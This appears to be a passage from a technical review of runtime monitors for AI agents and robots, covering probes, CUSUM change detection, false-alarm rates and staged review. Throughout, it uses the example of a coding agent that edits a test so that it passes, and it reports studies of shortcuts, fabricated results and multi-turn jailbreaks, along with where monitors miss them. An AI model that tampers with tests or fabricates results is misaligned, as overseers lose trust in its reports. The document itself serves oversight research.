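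In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) changed only the camera image to test OpenVLA, a model that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements, under new conditions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate on simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972.

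The AUC fell to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering it, without retraining the probe. The 0.972 does not show that the probe works on new episodes, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. The comparison also includes only failed runs, so the probe could score well by tracking progress through the episode, without detecting what was going wrong.

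The probe also raised frequent warnings when the image was undisturbed. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode, each of which would interrupt an operator. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot often failed even without a disturbance.

### Lead time measured against a clock

A long lead time can be misleading, because an alarm that uses no information about the agent can also go off early. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared robot monitors with a simple clock, which raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than most successful ones. In an example with a robot pushing a chair, a successful run ended at step 16 and a failed run at step 48. The clock raised its alarm at step 24, 24 steps before the failed run ended, without any information about the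 robot or the chair.

They compared the clock with an existing monitor, FIPER, using balanced accuracy, which averages recall and the share of successful runs with no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. In the PushT task, for example, the results were:

clock: (1.000 + 0.941)/2 = 0.97

FIPER: (0.983 + 0.441)/2 = 0.71

The clock does well because successful runs stop early, while failed runs continue to the step limit. In another experiment with 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for when a run stops raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

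Comparing runs that are still going at the same step removes this advantage. At a quarter of the maximum run length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. FIPER looked better on a measure that gives more credit to earlier alarms, and the clock never significantly beat it on that measure. Li and colleagues still conclude that nobody has yet shown that these monitors can give a useful warning of the onset of failure.

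Similar problems affect measurements on coding agents. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, one predictor had an AUC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of evidence. A live monitor could not tell when a run was a quarter complete, because it would not know the run's final length. The HackTrace results for parts of a turn have the same weakness.

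Some robot monitors aim to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one such monitor, Sentinel. *RESCUE* (2026) examines whether the robot can still recover when the alarm sounds, which the number of steps between the alarm and the failure does not show.

### Failing at a task and changing strategy

Many of these probes learn from whether the agent eventually fails, which is different from whether it changes strategy. A coding agent can fail after honestly trying to repair the function until its budget runs out. It can also switch to editing the test so that it passes. If the training labels come from that test, the cheating run counts as a success, and the probe learns to treat it as safe.

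Hidden tests could correct the label, but the cheating run would then be in the same class as an honest failure. This is a problem because the goal-drift probes had similar directions for different kinds of failure, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79. The researchers interpret these as a single "about-to-fail" axis. A monitor could use such an axis to detect many kinds of failure, but it would be poor at distinguishing a new strategy from an honest mistake.

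### Branching from a shared prefix

To isolate a change of strategy, investigators can start many continuations from the same point in an episode, so that they all share one prefix. For the coding agent, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Save the text and files at token 3,900, just after the second failure message.
2. Resume the agent 100 times with random sampling, and record which continuations edit the test. Suppose 30 do.
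3. Apply the probe at fixed distances from the branch, such as 20, 40 and 80 tokens, using only continuations in which the agent has not yet begun the edit.
4. Compare the scores of continuations that later edit the test with those that do not. If none has begun the edit yet, this gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs.
5. Repeat this for many prefixes, and test the probe on prefixes it did not see in training.
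6. Give a text monitor the same transcript up to each point and compare its AUC with the probe's.

At the branch, the AUC within a prefix must be 0.5, because all 100 continuations have the same hidden state. The best possible probe would give a 30% risk there. The investigators could check such estimates against the actual share of edits across many prefixes.

Once the continuations diverge, the probe may be able to distinguish them. If its AUC rises earlier than the text monitor's, the hidden states reveal the new strategy before a reader could recognise it. Resuming the agent from later tokens would show whether the probe's AUC rises before or after the commitment point. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* suggests using all the probe scores since the branch, because a sequence of scores distinguished future behaviour better than a single score did.

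Restoring the files can be difficult when researchers have recorded only the text. *MiRL* (2026) reruns the earlier commands in a fresh environment and keeps a prefix only if every command produces exactly the same output. This check excludes some prefixes because outputs can vary with time, chance or network conditions.

In *Where models change their minds*, Abdibayev (2026) ran a similar experiment for the data company Labelbox, using Gemma 3 27B on command-line tasks that allow shortcuts. Prefixes that led to both honest solutions and shortcuts were hard to find. Of 87 prefixes with 50 continuations each, only 29 produced at least ten of each kind. After further checks and sampling, Abdibayev had 682 continuations from 11 prefixes, with at least 20 of each kind per prefix.

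Abdibayev subtracted each prefix's average hidden state so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prefix, and tested the probe on prefixes it had not seen. The AUC was only 0.56–0.60, which was better than with shuffled labels but too weak for a useful alarm. Only one prefix showed a clear separation on its own, and on that prefix the probe beat a text classifier by just 0.0003.

The experiment averaged hidden states over the response, so it did not strictly test prediction before the action. Averaging may also have hidden a brief signal, as it can in HackTrace. Most of the shortcuts were omissions, superficial checks or fabricated results, and attempts to tamper with tests were rare. The result is evidence against a strong, general signal for shortcuts in this model, but it provides little evidence about test editing.

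The model's behaviour showed more clearly when it had settled on a course of action. Both outcomes were still possible after its first action, but its later behaviour became much more predictable once it had seen the first terminal output and reacted to it. In one task, the share of continuations that took a shortcut rose from 4% to 59% after a search found a particular program on the system.

When Abdibayev also reversed what the first output indicated, the rate of shortcuts shifted by about 29% on average, compared with about 12% when the wording changed but the facts did not. A probe cannot use information that has not yet reached the model. If the coding agent's switch depends on what the second failure message contains, a probe can estimate only a general risk before token 3,900, and a more specific prediction has a lead time of at most 250 tokens.

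## How quickly an onset can be detected, and at what rate of false alarms

When a switch depends on information that arrives at the last moment, a monitor can't predict it and has to detect the new mode after onset. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. In the coding episode, the monitor has 150 tokens to detect the switch before the edit to the test file takes effect.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version of the problem. Observations, such as a probe's scores, arrive one at a time and follow one probability distribution before the onset and another from the onset onwards. After each observation, a *stopping rule* determines whether to raise the alarm, using only the observations so far.

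Every stopping rule trades delay against false alarms. In one simulated example from Xie and colleagues, the average of noisy observations rose slightly at observation 500. A rule with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have let the rule react sooner, but it caused a false alarm at observation 112.

### The CUSUM rule

The best-known stopping rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total S of the evidence for a change:

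Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log [f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)])

Here f₀(x) is the probability density of observation x before the onset, and f₁(x) is its density afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), is positive when the observation is more likely under the new mode. The total starts at 0, and the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both modes, and average 0 while the coding agent repairs the function and 1 while it targets the test. The log-likelihood ratio for a score x is then x − 0.5. The table shows CUSUM applied to these ratios with a threshold of 3.

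| Observation | Probe score | Log-likelihood ratio | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 (onset) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 (alarm) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The onset is at observation 3 and the alarm at observation 5, so the delay is two steps. The scores in this example are above the new mode's average of 1. An average score adds only 0.5 to the total, so reaching the threshold would normally take about six observations.

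The total can't fall below zero, which matters most in long episodes. Without that limit, 4,000 tokens of honest repair would bring the total to about −2,000, and it would return to zero only after the agent had targeted the test for another 4,000 tokens.

A simpler rule, the Shewhart chart, compares each log-likelihood ratio with a threshold and ignores earlier ratios. With a threshold of 3, it would have missed the change in the table because the largest value is 1.5. A low enough threshold would catch the change but cause more false alarms.

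### Lorden's bound

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved a lower limit on the delay of any stopping rule. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, Lorden measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and delay by its expected value in the worst case. For large γ, the bound is approximately:

delay ≥ ln γ / D

γ is the mean number of observations between false alarms. D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the onset, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence each observation supplies. An alarm that is rarely false requires about ln γ units of evidence, and each observation brings D of them. CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer.

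In the example with average scores of 0 and 1, D is 0.5. If the monitor may raise one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the floor is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 observations, which is a small part of the 150 tokens between onset and edit. But at that rate the monitor would raise about four false alarms before the agent turned to the test. Allowing only one per million tokens raises the floor to about 28 tokens, which is still early enough. The floor only doubles when false alarms become a thousand times rarer here, because the bound depends on the logarithm of γ.

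A delay of fourteen tool calls would be far too long, because the agent turns to the test at step 6 and edits it at step 7. To detect the change from a single step with γ = 1,000, the monitor would need an observation about 1,000 times as likely under the new mode as under the old one, or about 6.9 units of evidence.

A monitor that checks an agent once per step may have too few steps to detect a failure before the episode ends. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on healthy runs to predict an agent's next step from its text, token probabilities and actions, and used CUSUM to accumulate the prediction errors. On 1,882 runs from an outside benchmark, the main monitor had an AUC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. In 61% of the failed runs, the episode ended within three steps of onset,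 and the monitor detected none of these failures. It detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining after onset, but these made up only 7% of all failures.

Average delay is also a poor measure when there is a deadline. In the coding episode, an alarm 149 tokens after onset comes just before the edit, but one two tokens later is too late. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recommends maximising the probability of an alarm within the permitted time instead. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) derives the best rule for that goal, which combines evidence from the most recent observations within the permitted window. If the window contains only one observation, the best rule is the Shewhart chart. A monitor that gets one reading per tool call and must stop the next action therefore gains nothing from accumulating evidence across readings.

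### Detecting the onset of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compares real detectors with Lorden's bound. The detectors had to find where a language model begins to make claims that its source documents don't support. Human annotators had marked such passages in 943 of 2,700 responses. The detectors used 33 features per token, including the model's token probabilities and a measure of whether the source supports the text, but they did not use hidden states.

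Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 per token. If one false alarm is allowed per 100 tokens, the minimum detection delay is ln(100)/D, or about 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower than this and missed most onsets.

| Detector | Mean delay for onsets caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, token by token | 17.9 | 40% |
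| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, had the shortest delays in the table, at 11–13 tokens, but caught the fewest onsets, under a third. An average delay that includes only detected onsets can be shorter because the detector misses the slow cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average rose to 56–66 tokens.

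Even these results come with many false alarms. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one for every response without a hallucination. The hallucinated passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so many ended before a detector could gather enough evidence. A coding agent that stays in its new mode for 150 tokens would give a detector more time.

### Weak scores cause most of the delay

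Better accumulation of evidence across tokens explains only a small part of the differences in delay between detectors. The linear and nonlinear classifiers both judged each token separately, but replacing the first with the second cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier saved another 4.5 tokens. Switching to the recurrent network saved a further 1.9 tokens, which was within the margin of error.

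The same problem explains most of the distance from the floor. Itkin calculated that the recurrent network's score supplied only 0.78 units of evidence per token, although the features contained an estimated 3.5. Lorden's formula then gives a delay of 4.6/0.78 = 5.9 tokens, 4.5 times the floor. The remaining difference, from 5.9 to the observed 11.5, arises because the formula assumes independent observations and a long detection time. The network's scores for neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94.

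A simple approximation shows what would make a score more useful:

evidence per token ≈ 2m²/σ²

where m is half the gap between the average scores in the two modes and σ is the standard deviation of the score before the onset. In the coding example, m is 0.5 and σ is 1, which gives 0.5 again. Doubling the gap would supply four times as much evidence and reduce the 14-token floor to 3.5 tokens. Multiplying every score by ten would change nothing, because m and σ would grow together.

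Itkin's attempts to improve the score had little effect. Reshaping the score to match the observed frequency of hallucinations added only 12% to the evidence per token. Training the network to reduce σ reduced m by the same proportion. A new feature based on the model's repeated answers added information, but the retrained detector was no faster. Itkin suggests that hidden states might separate the two conditions better but did not test them.

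The floor is also uncertain. The estimate of 3.5 for D assumes that the features follow independent normal distributions, and a CUSUM rule based on the same assumption took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier. Another estimate of D gave 2.8, for a floor of 1.6 tokens. Many of the features overlap between neighbouring tokens, so each token adds less new evidence than the formula assumes. This would raise the floor and make the gap smaller, although Itkin concludes from the overlap that the true gap is larger than measured.

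### Assumptions that may fail for strategy switches

Independence is the most doubtful assumption for a monitor that reads hidden states. Successive states share almost all of their context, so a second high score may add little evidence to the first. If ten tokens supplied only as much evidence as one independent token, D in the coding example would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the floor on detection delay would rise to 138 tokens, leaving 12 tokens before the edit.

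The standard model also assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same until the onset. A coding agent reads files, changes code and runs tests, and each activity may shift a probe's score even if the agent hasn't switched to an unsafe strategy. Two failure messages could raise the score for many tokens while the agent continues to repair the function. CUSUM would add up those small increases and eventually raise a false alarm.

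An agent's behaviour may keep changing after the onset. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a monitor should allow for this, and for each observation to depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might consider editing the test, return to the function for 20 tokens and then go back to the test. If the change is gradual, the first tokens contain little evidence of it, so detection will take longer than the minimum delay calculated from the fully developed mode.

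Itkin's annotators could mark the first unsupported word in the text. A change of strategy may not be visible in the text, so investigators have to estimate its onset, for example by resuming the model from many points. An error of 30 tokens in that estimate would be larger than most of the delays in Itkin's table.

### False alarms over a whole episode

A small false-alarm rate per token becomes a large one per episode. If each of 120 independent tokens has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

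1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.70

or 70%. To keep the chance for the whole response at 1%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.008%. Over 4,000 tokens, it would have to be about 0.00025%. The robot monitor that averaged 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode had the same problem, although its threshold flagged only 5% of individual steps.

False alarms also accumulate when checks are less frequent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over 10 independent checks and 64% over 20. Correlation between checks usually makes the increase smaller. If all 10 checks always gave the same result, the rate would stay at 5%. An investigator therefore can't derive the rate per episode from the rate per token and has to measure it on complete episodes.

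*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe response as a false alarm if any step in it crosses the threshold. It sets the threshold from labelled examples, with a small correction for the limited sample. With 99 safe responses and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, at most four may cross the threshold. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, this method raised alarms earlier than more complex sequential tests, though those tests sometimes caught more cases.

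A low false-alarm target also requires enough safe episodes to confirm it. Gao shows that confirming a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent episodes. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no false alarm in 59 episodes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a 1% target, the same calculation gives 299 episodes. Tokens from the same episode aren't independent, so thousands of tokens from a few episodes can't replace more episodes.

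Gao also found that a probe with a high AUC can fail to raise any useful alarms. One probe predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, with an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts. Gao then grouped ten attempts at each task into one case and used separate data to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5% of cases. No score in the test exceeded that threshold, so the probe raised no false alarms but also caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. With a looser threshold, meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, it caught four of the 38, again with no false alarms. AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on one set of data will work on another.

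Other monitors in the study raised false alarms more often than intended, in 18.7–20.0% of cases instead of 10%. Dubey found that a monitor calibrated on one language model wrongly flagged 75% of healthy runs when applied to another. Its AUC on the new model was 0.527, but recalibrating it there raised the AUC to 0.885.

### Most alarms can be false when cheating is rare

Even a low false-alarm rate per episode can produce more false alarms than real ones. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of runs with a neutral prompt and read-only tests. Their best monitor, which combines hidden states with features of the finished files, caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1% in their main test. If both figures held for 10,000 runs with the neutral prompt, the result would be:

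| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 89 |
| No shortcut | 9,910 | 99 |

Of 188 alarms, 89 would be real, a precision of 47%. If recall stayed at 99%, precision would be 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 23% with a rate of 3.0%. The hidden-state probe had these two false-alarm rates on new prompts. A monitor that had to decide before the files were finished would probably have lower recall, which would reduce precision further.

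Computer security has faced this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false alarms a day, for a precision of roughly two-thirds. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and its precision would fall to 2%. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms that were so often false.

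*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models that try to predict unethical actions. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful and requires at least 75% recall and 70% precision. At 75% recall, a monitor can meet the precision requirement only if it flags no more than 2.8% of harmless cases. None of the models in the study met both requirements.

### What a study should report besides AUC

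A study of runtime monitoring should fix the threshold before the final test and then compare the timing of the alarms with the onset. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* does this for text that degenerates into repeating loops. It chooses a threshold that flags at most 5% of healthy responses in one dataset, applies it to another, and records where the first alarm falls.

Monitors with almost the same AUC raised their alarms at very different times. On one model, a probe with an AUC of 0.999 typically raised its first alarm 172 tokens before the loop began. A rule that checked only whether the response had reached its maximum length also had an AUC of 0.999, but its alarm typically came 3,276 tokens after the loop began. On another model, a probe with an AUC of 0.992 typically raised its alarm 108 tokens after the loop began.

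An alarm before the onset may be a coincidence, so the study compares each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate. On the first model, 66% of the degenerate responses that the probe flagged had their first alarm before the onset, compared with 25% of those that random alarms flagged. A probe for a coding agent needs the same comparison.

The next table lists what a study of the coding agent should report. The results are invented and assume 100 episodes in which the agent edited the test and 1,000 in which it failed the same number of repairs but remained honest.

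| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Method of locating the onset | Resuming the model at every tenth token |
| False alarms per honest episode, intended and actual | 1% intended, 1.4% actual |
| Alarms before the edit | 60 of 100 episodes |
| Late alarms and misses | 25 late, 15 missed |
| Median detection delay, including misses | 110 tokens |
| Median lead time of the 60 alarms in time | 40 tokens |
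| Precision if 0.9% of episodes contain an edit | 36% |
| Text monitor at the same false-alarm rate | 45 alarms before the edit |

Recall over complete episodes would be 85% here, but an alarm came in time to stop only 60% of the edits. Counting the 15 misses as longer than any observed delay allows the median delay to include them, which avoids the problem in Itkin's averages. Investigators should calculate margins of error from independent tasks instead of tokens.

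They should also repeat the measurements on unfamiliar tasks without changing the threshold. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, a probe on Llama raised its first alarm before the onset in 59% of the loops it flagged on familiar prompt sources, but in only 20% on new ones. It still flagged almost every loop on the new sources, so recall alone would not have shown the drop.

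## From an alarm to a prevented action

After an alarm at token 4,090, the edit to the test file still takes effect at token 4,150 unless the software that runs the agent's commands blocks it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. Developers now commonly do this with a language model that reviews the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning or both.

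### Holding a tool call

A tool call is only text until the software executes it. The coding agent writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a file path and a new expected value, and the software runs the call once the text is complete. A monitor can use that interval as follows:

1. While the agent writes, a probe scores each token from hidden states that the model has already computed.
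2. When the agent completes a tool call, the software compares the probe's score with a threshold before executing anything.
3. If the score is too high, the software holds the call and sends it to a slower reviewer, which may be a language model or a person. The call runs only if the reviewer approves it.

The 60 tokens between the alarm and the edit take 1.5 seconds at 25 ms per token, about the speed in the HackTrace experiments. A language model that needs five seconds to review the call would finish 3.5 seconds after the edit. If the software holds the call until the review ends, the review finishes before the edit.

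Holding the call gives the reviewer more time but no new tokens to examine, because the agent writes nothing while it waits for a result. The reviewer does have the complete command, which was not available to the probe at token 4,090. A command that replaces the expected value with whatever the function returns is much easier to judge than a half-finished plan.

Holding calls for review also slows the agent down. If an episode contains 40 tool calls and each review takes five seconds, reviewing all of them adds 200 seconds, while reviewing 5% of them adds 10 seconds on average. A false alarm that only holds a call delays the task by a few seconds instead of making it fail, so the operator can set a lower threshold than for an alarm that ends the episode.

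The operator also has to decide what happens after a rejection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions automated safeguards and human review as responses to concerning behaviour. If the software only returns an error, the plan to change the test stays in the agent's context. The agent may then try another route, such as editing the file indirectly through a script, which Sarfati's overwrite probe often missed. Restarting from token 3,900 removes the plan but not the two failures that preceded it, so the agent may switch again. Asking the developer whether the test is wrong would address the cause.

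### Reversible and irreversible actions

If the agent works in a copy of the code, an alarm only has to come before the software merges that copy into the real project, because the altered test does no harm until then. Suppose the merge happens at token 4,600. An alarm at token 4,200 comes 50 tokens after the edit but 400 tokens before the merge, which is early enough to stop it. The software can also run the original tests on the agent's version before merging. The function would still fail them, which would expose the cheating without any probe.

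| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Latest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting a file in a copy | Yes, by discarding the copy | Before the merge |
| Deleting a live file that has a backup | Partly, because changes since the backup are lost | Before the call |
| Sending an email | No | Before the call |
| Uploading customer records to an outside site | No | Before the call |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system it runs in as well as the command. A test that is safe in an isolated copy could delete real records if it connects to a live database.

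Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. Searching the customer database is a sensible start, but the agent then holds private records and could pass them on. The study models such episodes as an absorbing Markov chain, which has a transition matrix like the one for modes, plus a violation state that the agent cannot leave. In an invented example, an agent with private records has a 20% chance of leaking them at each step, so the chance of a leak within three steps is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A monitor could start holding outgoing messages as soon as the agent opens the records.

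The *SafetyDrift* monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they occurred, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. Only some types of task had a sharp point of no return. Every agent in the experiments eventually committed a violation if left unsupervised, so the monitor's results may not hold for ordinary work. The false-positive rate would be more acceptable if an alarm triggered a brief hold than if it shut the agent down.

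### A cheap probe and a slower reviewer

Staged monitoring checks every case with a monitor that needs few resources and a small share of cases with one that needs more. In an invented example, a coding agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 20 are harmful. The first monitor, a probe, flags 18 of the harmful calls and 5% of the harmless ones, so the second monitor, a reviewer, checks 517 calls. If the reviewer rejects 16 of the 18 harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones it checks, the system blocks 16 harmful calls and about five harmless ones. Blocking every call the probe flagged would have blocked 499 harmless calls. However, the reviewer never receives the two harmful calls that the probe missed, and it may make more mistakes than usual on the harmless calls it receives because these are the ones suspicious enough for the probe to flag.

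In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a staged system on Llama-3.3-70B. They used synthetic examples to train probes to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning text suggesting that the model's output could lead to significant harm. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use. The mean AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation because they reused hidden states that the model had already computed.

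At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be good enough alone if false alarms directly affected users, but that probes could work well as a first filter.

In their system, the language model reviews the cases where the probe is least certain, instead of those with the highest scores. They rank all the cases by probe score, send those closest to the median to the language model, and average its scores with the probe's. With 1,000 cases and a 10% review budget, the middle 100 go to review. This works partly because half the cases in each test set were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of a coding agent's tool calls were harmful, the median call would be clearly harmless, so an operator would have to review calls near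 the alarm threshold instead.

Combining the probe with a language-model reviewer beat using either alone, except when the reviewer was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model. Even then, the combination came close to the reviewer's performance with a fraction of the compute. The combination also helped when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

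Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes will run also improved their average AUC, and with more examples they overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 such examples. The researchers did not give the language-model monitors the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes.

The probe still made some crude errors. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also detects risky situations rather than changes in the agent's strategy, so it would probably be of little use for catching an edit to a low-stakes test.

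### Long contexts and changing inputs

A coding agent's context can get very long, which causes problems for probes trained on short text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes in the table on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

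| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

As with HackTrace, averaging the scores over the whole prompt hides a short attack, and the highest single score is sensitive to noise. Both problems get worse as the prompt gets longer. An average over a ten-token window is less sensitive to a single unusual token and is still high when the window covers the attack.

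Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Other changes in the input still led to missed attacks. The 10-token probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs, missed 14% and 21%.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with Gemini. The system uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining inputs to the language model. One version had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But the study covers only user inputs, and the researchers did not test whether a monitor could flag a response partway through.

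*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) follows a model's hidden states over several turns of a conversation to detect attacks in which a user builds trust, gradually steers the model towards a forbidden subject and finally makes a harmful request. After each user message, a probe reads the current hidden state and five numbers that describe how the state has moved. For example, if successive movements have lengths 3, 4 and 8, the total distance is 15, the average is 5 and the latest acceleration is 4. Another of the numbers is the cosine similarity between the latest two states.

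On synthetic conversations, adding these numbers raised the detection rate from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% false positives. In conversations with a longer steering phase, probes flagged 66–83% of attacks before the first openly harmful turn. The average lead was 1.2–1.6 turns, which would be enough to hold the model's next response.

Probes trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless real chats. With training on both synthetic and real conversations, the best result was 89.4% detection with 2.4% false positives on a mixed test set. Detection on the real chats alone was only 47–71%, and the probes did not transfer between models.

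Without the hidden state itself, the five movement numbers detected 87–93% of attacks but also flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations. Harmless conversations change direction too, and the total distance can only grow as a conversation gets longer.

### Strategies that nobody has labelled

All these probes learned from examples of what they were meant to detect. A coding agent might find a shortcut that appears in no training set, and HackTrace became much worse at detecting test tampering when its training data contained no examples of it. The alternative is *anomaly detection*, which learns only what normal behaviour looks like and flags anything far from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a version for model internals that would flag an action taken for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are.

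A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance* of a hidden state h from normal hidden states:

distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the normal states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose normal states average (0, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and no correlation between the two numbers. The state (0, 3) then has a distance of 1, while (3, 0) has a distance of 3, because the first number normally varies less and a deviation of 3 is rarer there.

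The formula does not measure harm. An agent that usually debugs by adding print statements might instead search the project's history for the change that introduced the bug. Its hidden states could then be as far from normal as they would be during a new kind of cheating. The table shows what an operator might expect from each kind of monitor.

| What the agent does | Classifier trained on test edits | Detector trained on normal repairs |
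|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function as usual | No alarm | No alarm |
| Changes the expected value | Alarm | Alarm, if such edits are unusual |
| Uses an unfamiliar shortcut | Often no alarm | Alarm, if the hidden states are unusual |
| Tries a new debugging method | No alarm | Often an alarm |

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether such detectors can recognise when a model changes how it reaches its answers. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers and then had to identify when a model used the faulty rule on harder questions.

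On several arithmetic tasks, the best detectors reached an AUC of 1.0. But on questions about city populations and text sentiment, the average AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was close to 0.5, although the model had learned the faulty rule. Most methods based on hidden states did well or badly on the same tasks, so combining them would add little. The detectors also worked about equally well when both rules gave the same answer, so they may have recognised a different way of reasoning, or merely the type of name in the prompt.

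Adding anomaly detection to an ordinary safety classifier modestly improves recall. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a restricted set of failures and tested them on seven other kinds. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, average recall was 38.8%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance as an anomaly score raised it to 44.8%. No method they tested reached 20% recall on insecure code or deception about tool calls, the failures closest to the coding agent.

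They also translated safe conversations into Swahili, which did not appear in the training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing average recall on the unsafe conversations. An operator could similarly review a new debugging method and add it to the normal data, but if the reviewer wrongly approved a shortcut, it would also count as normal.

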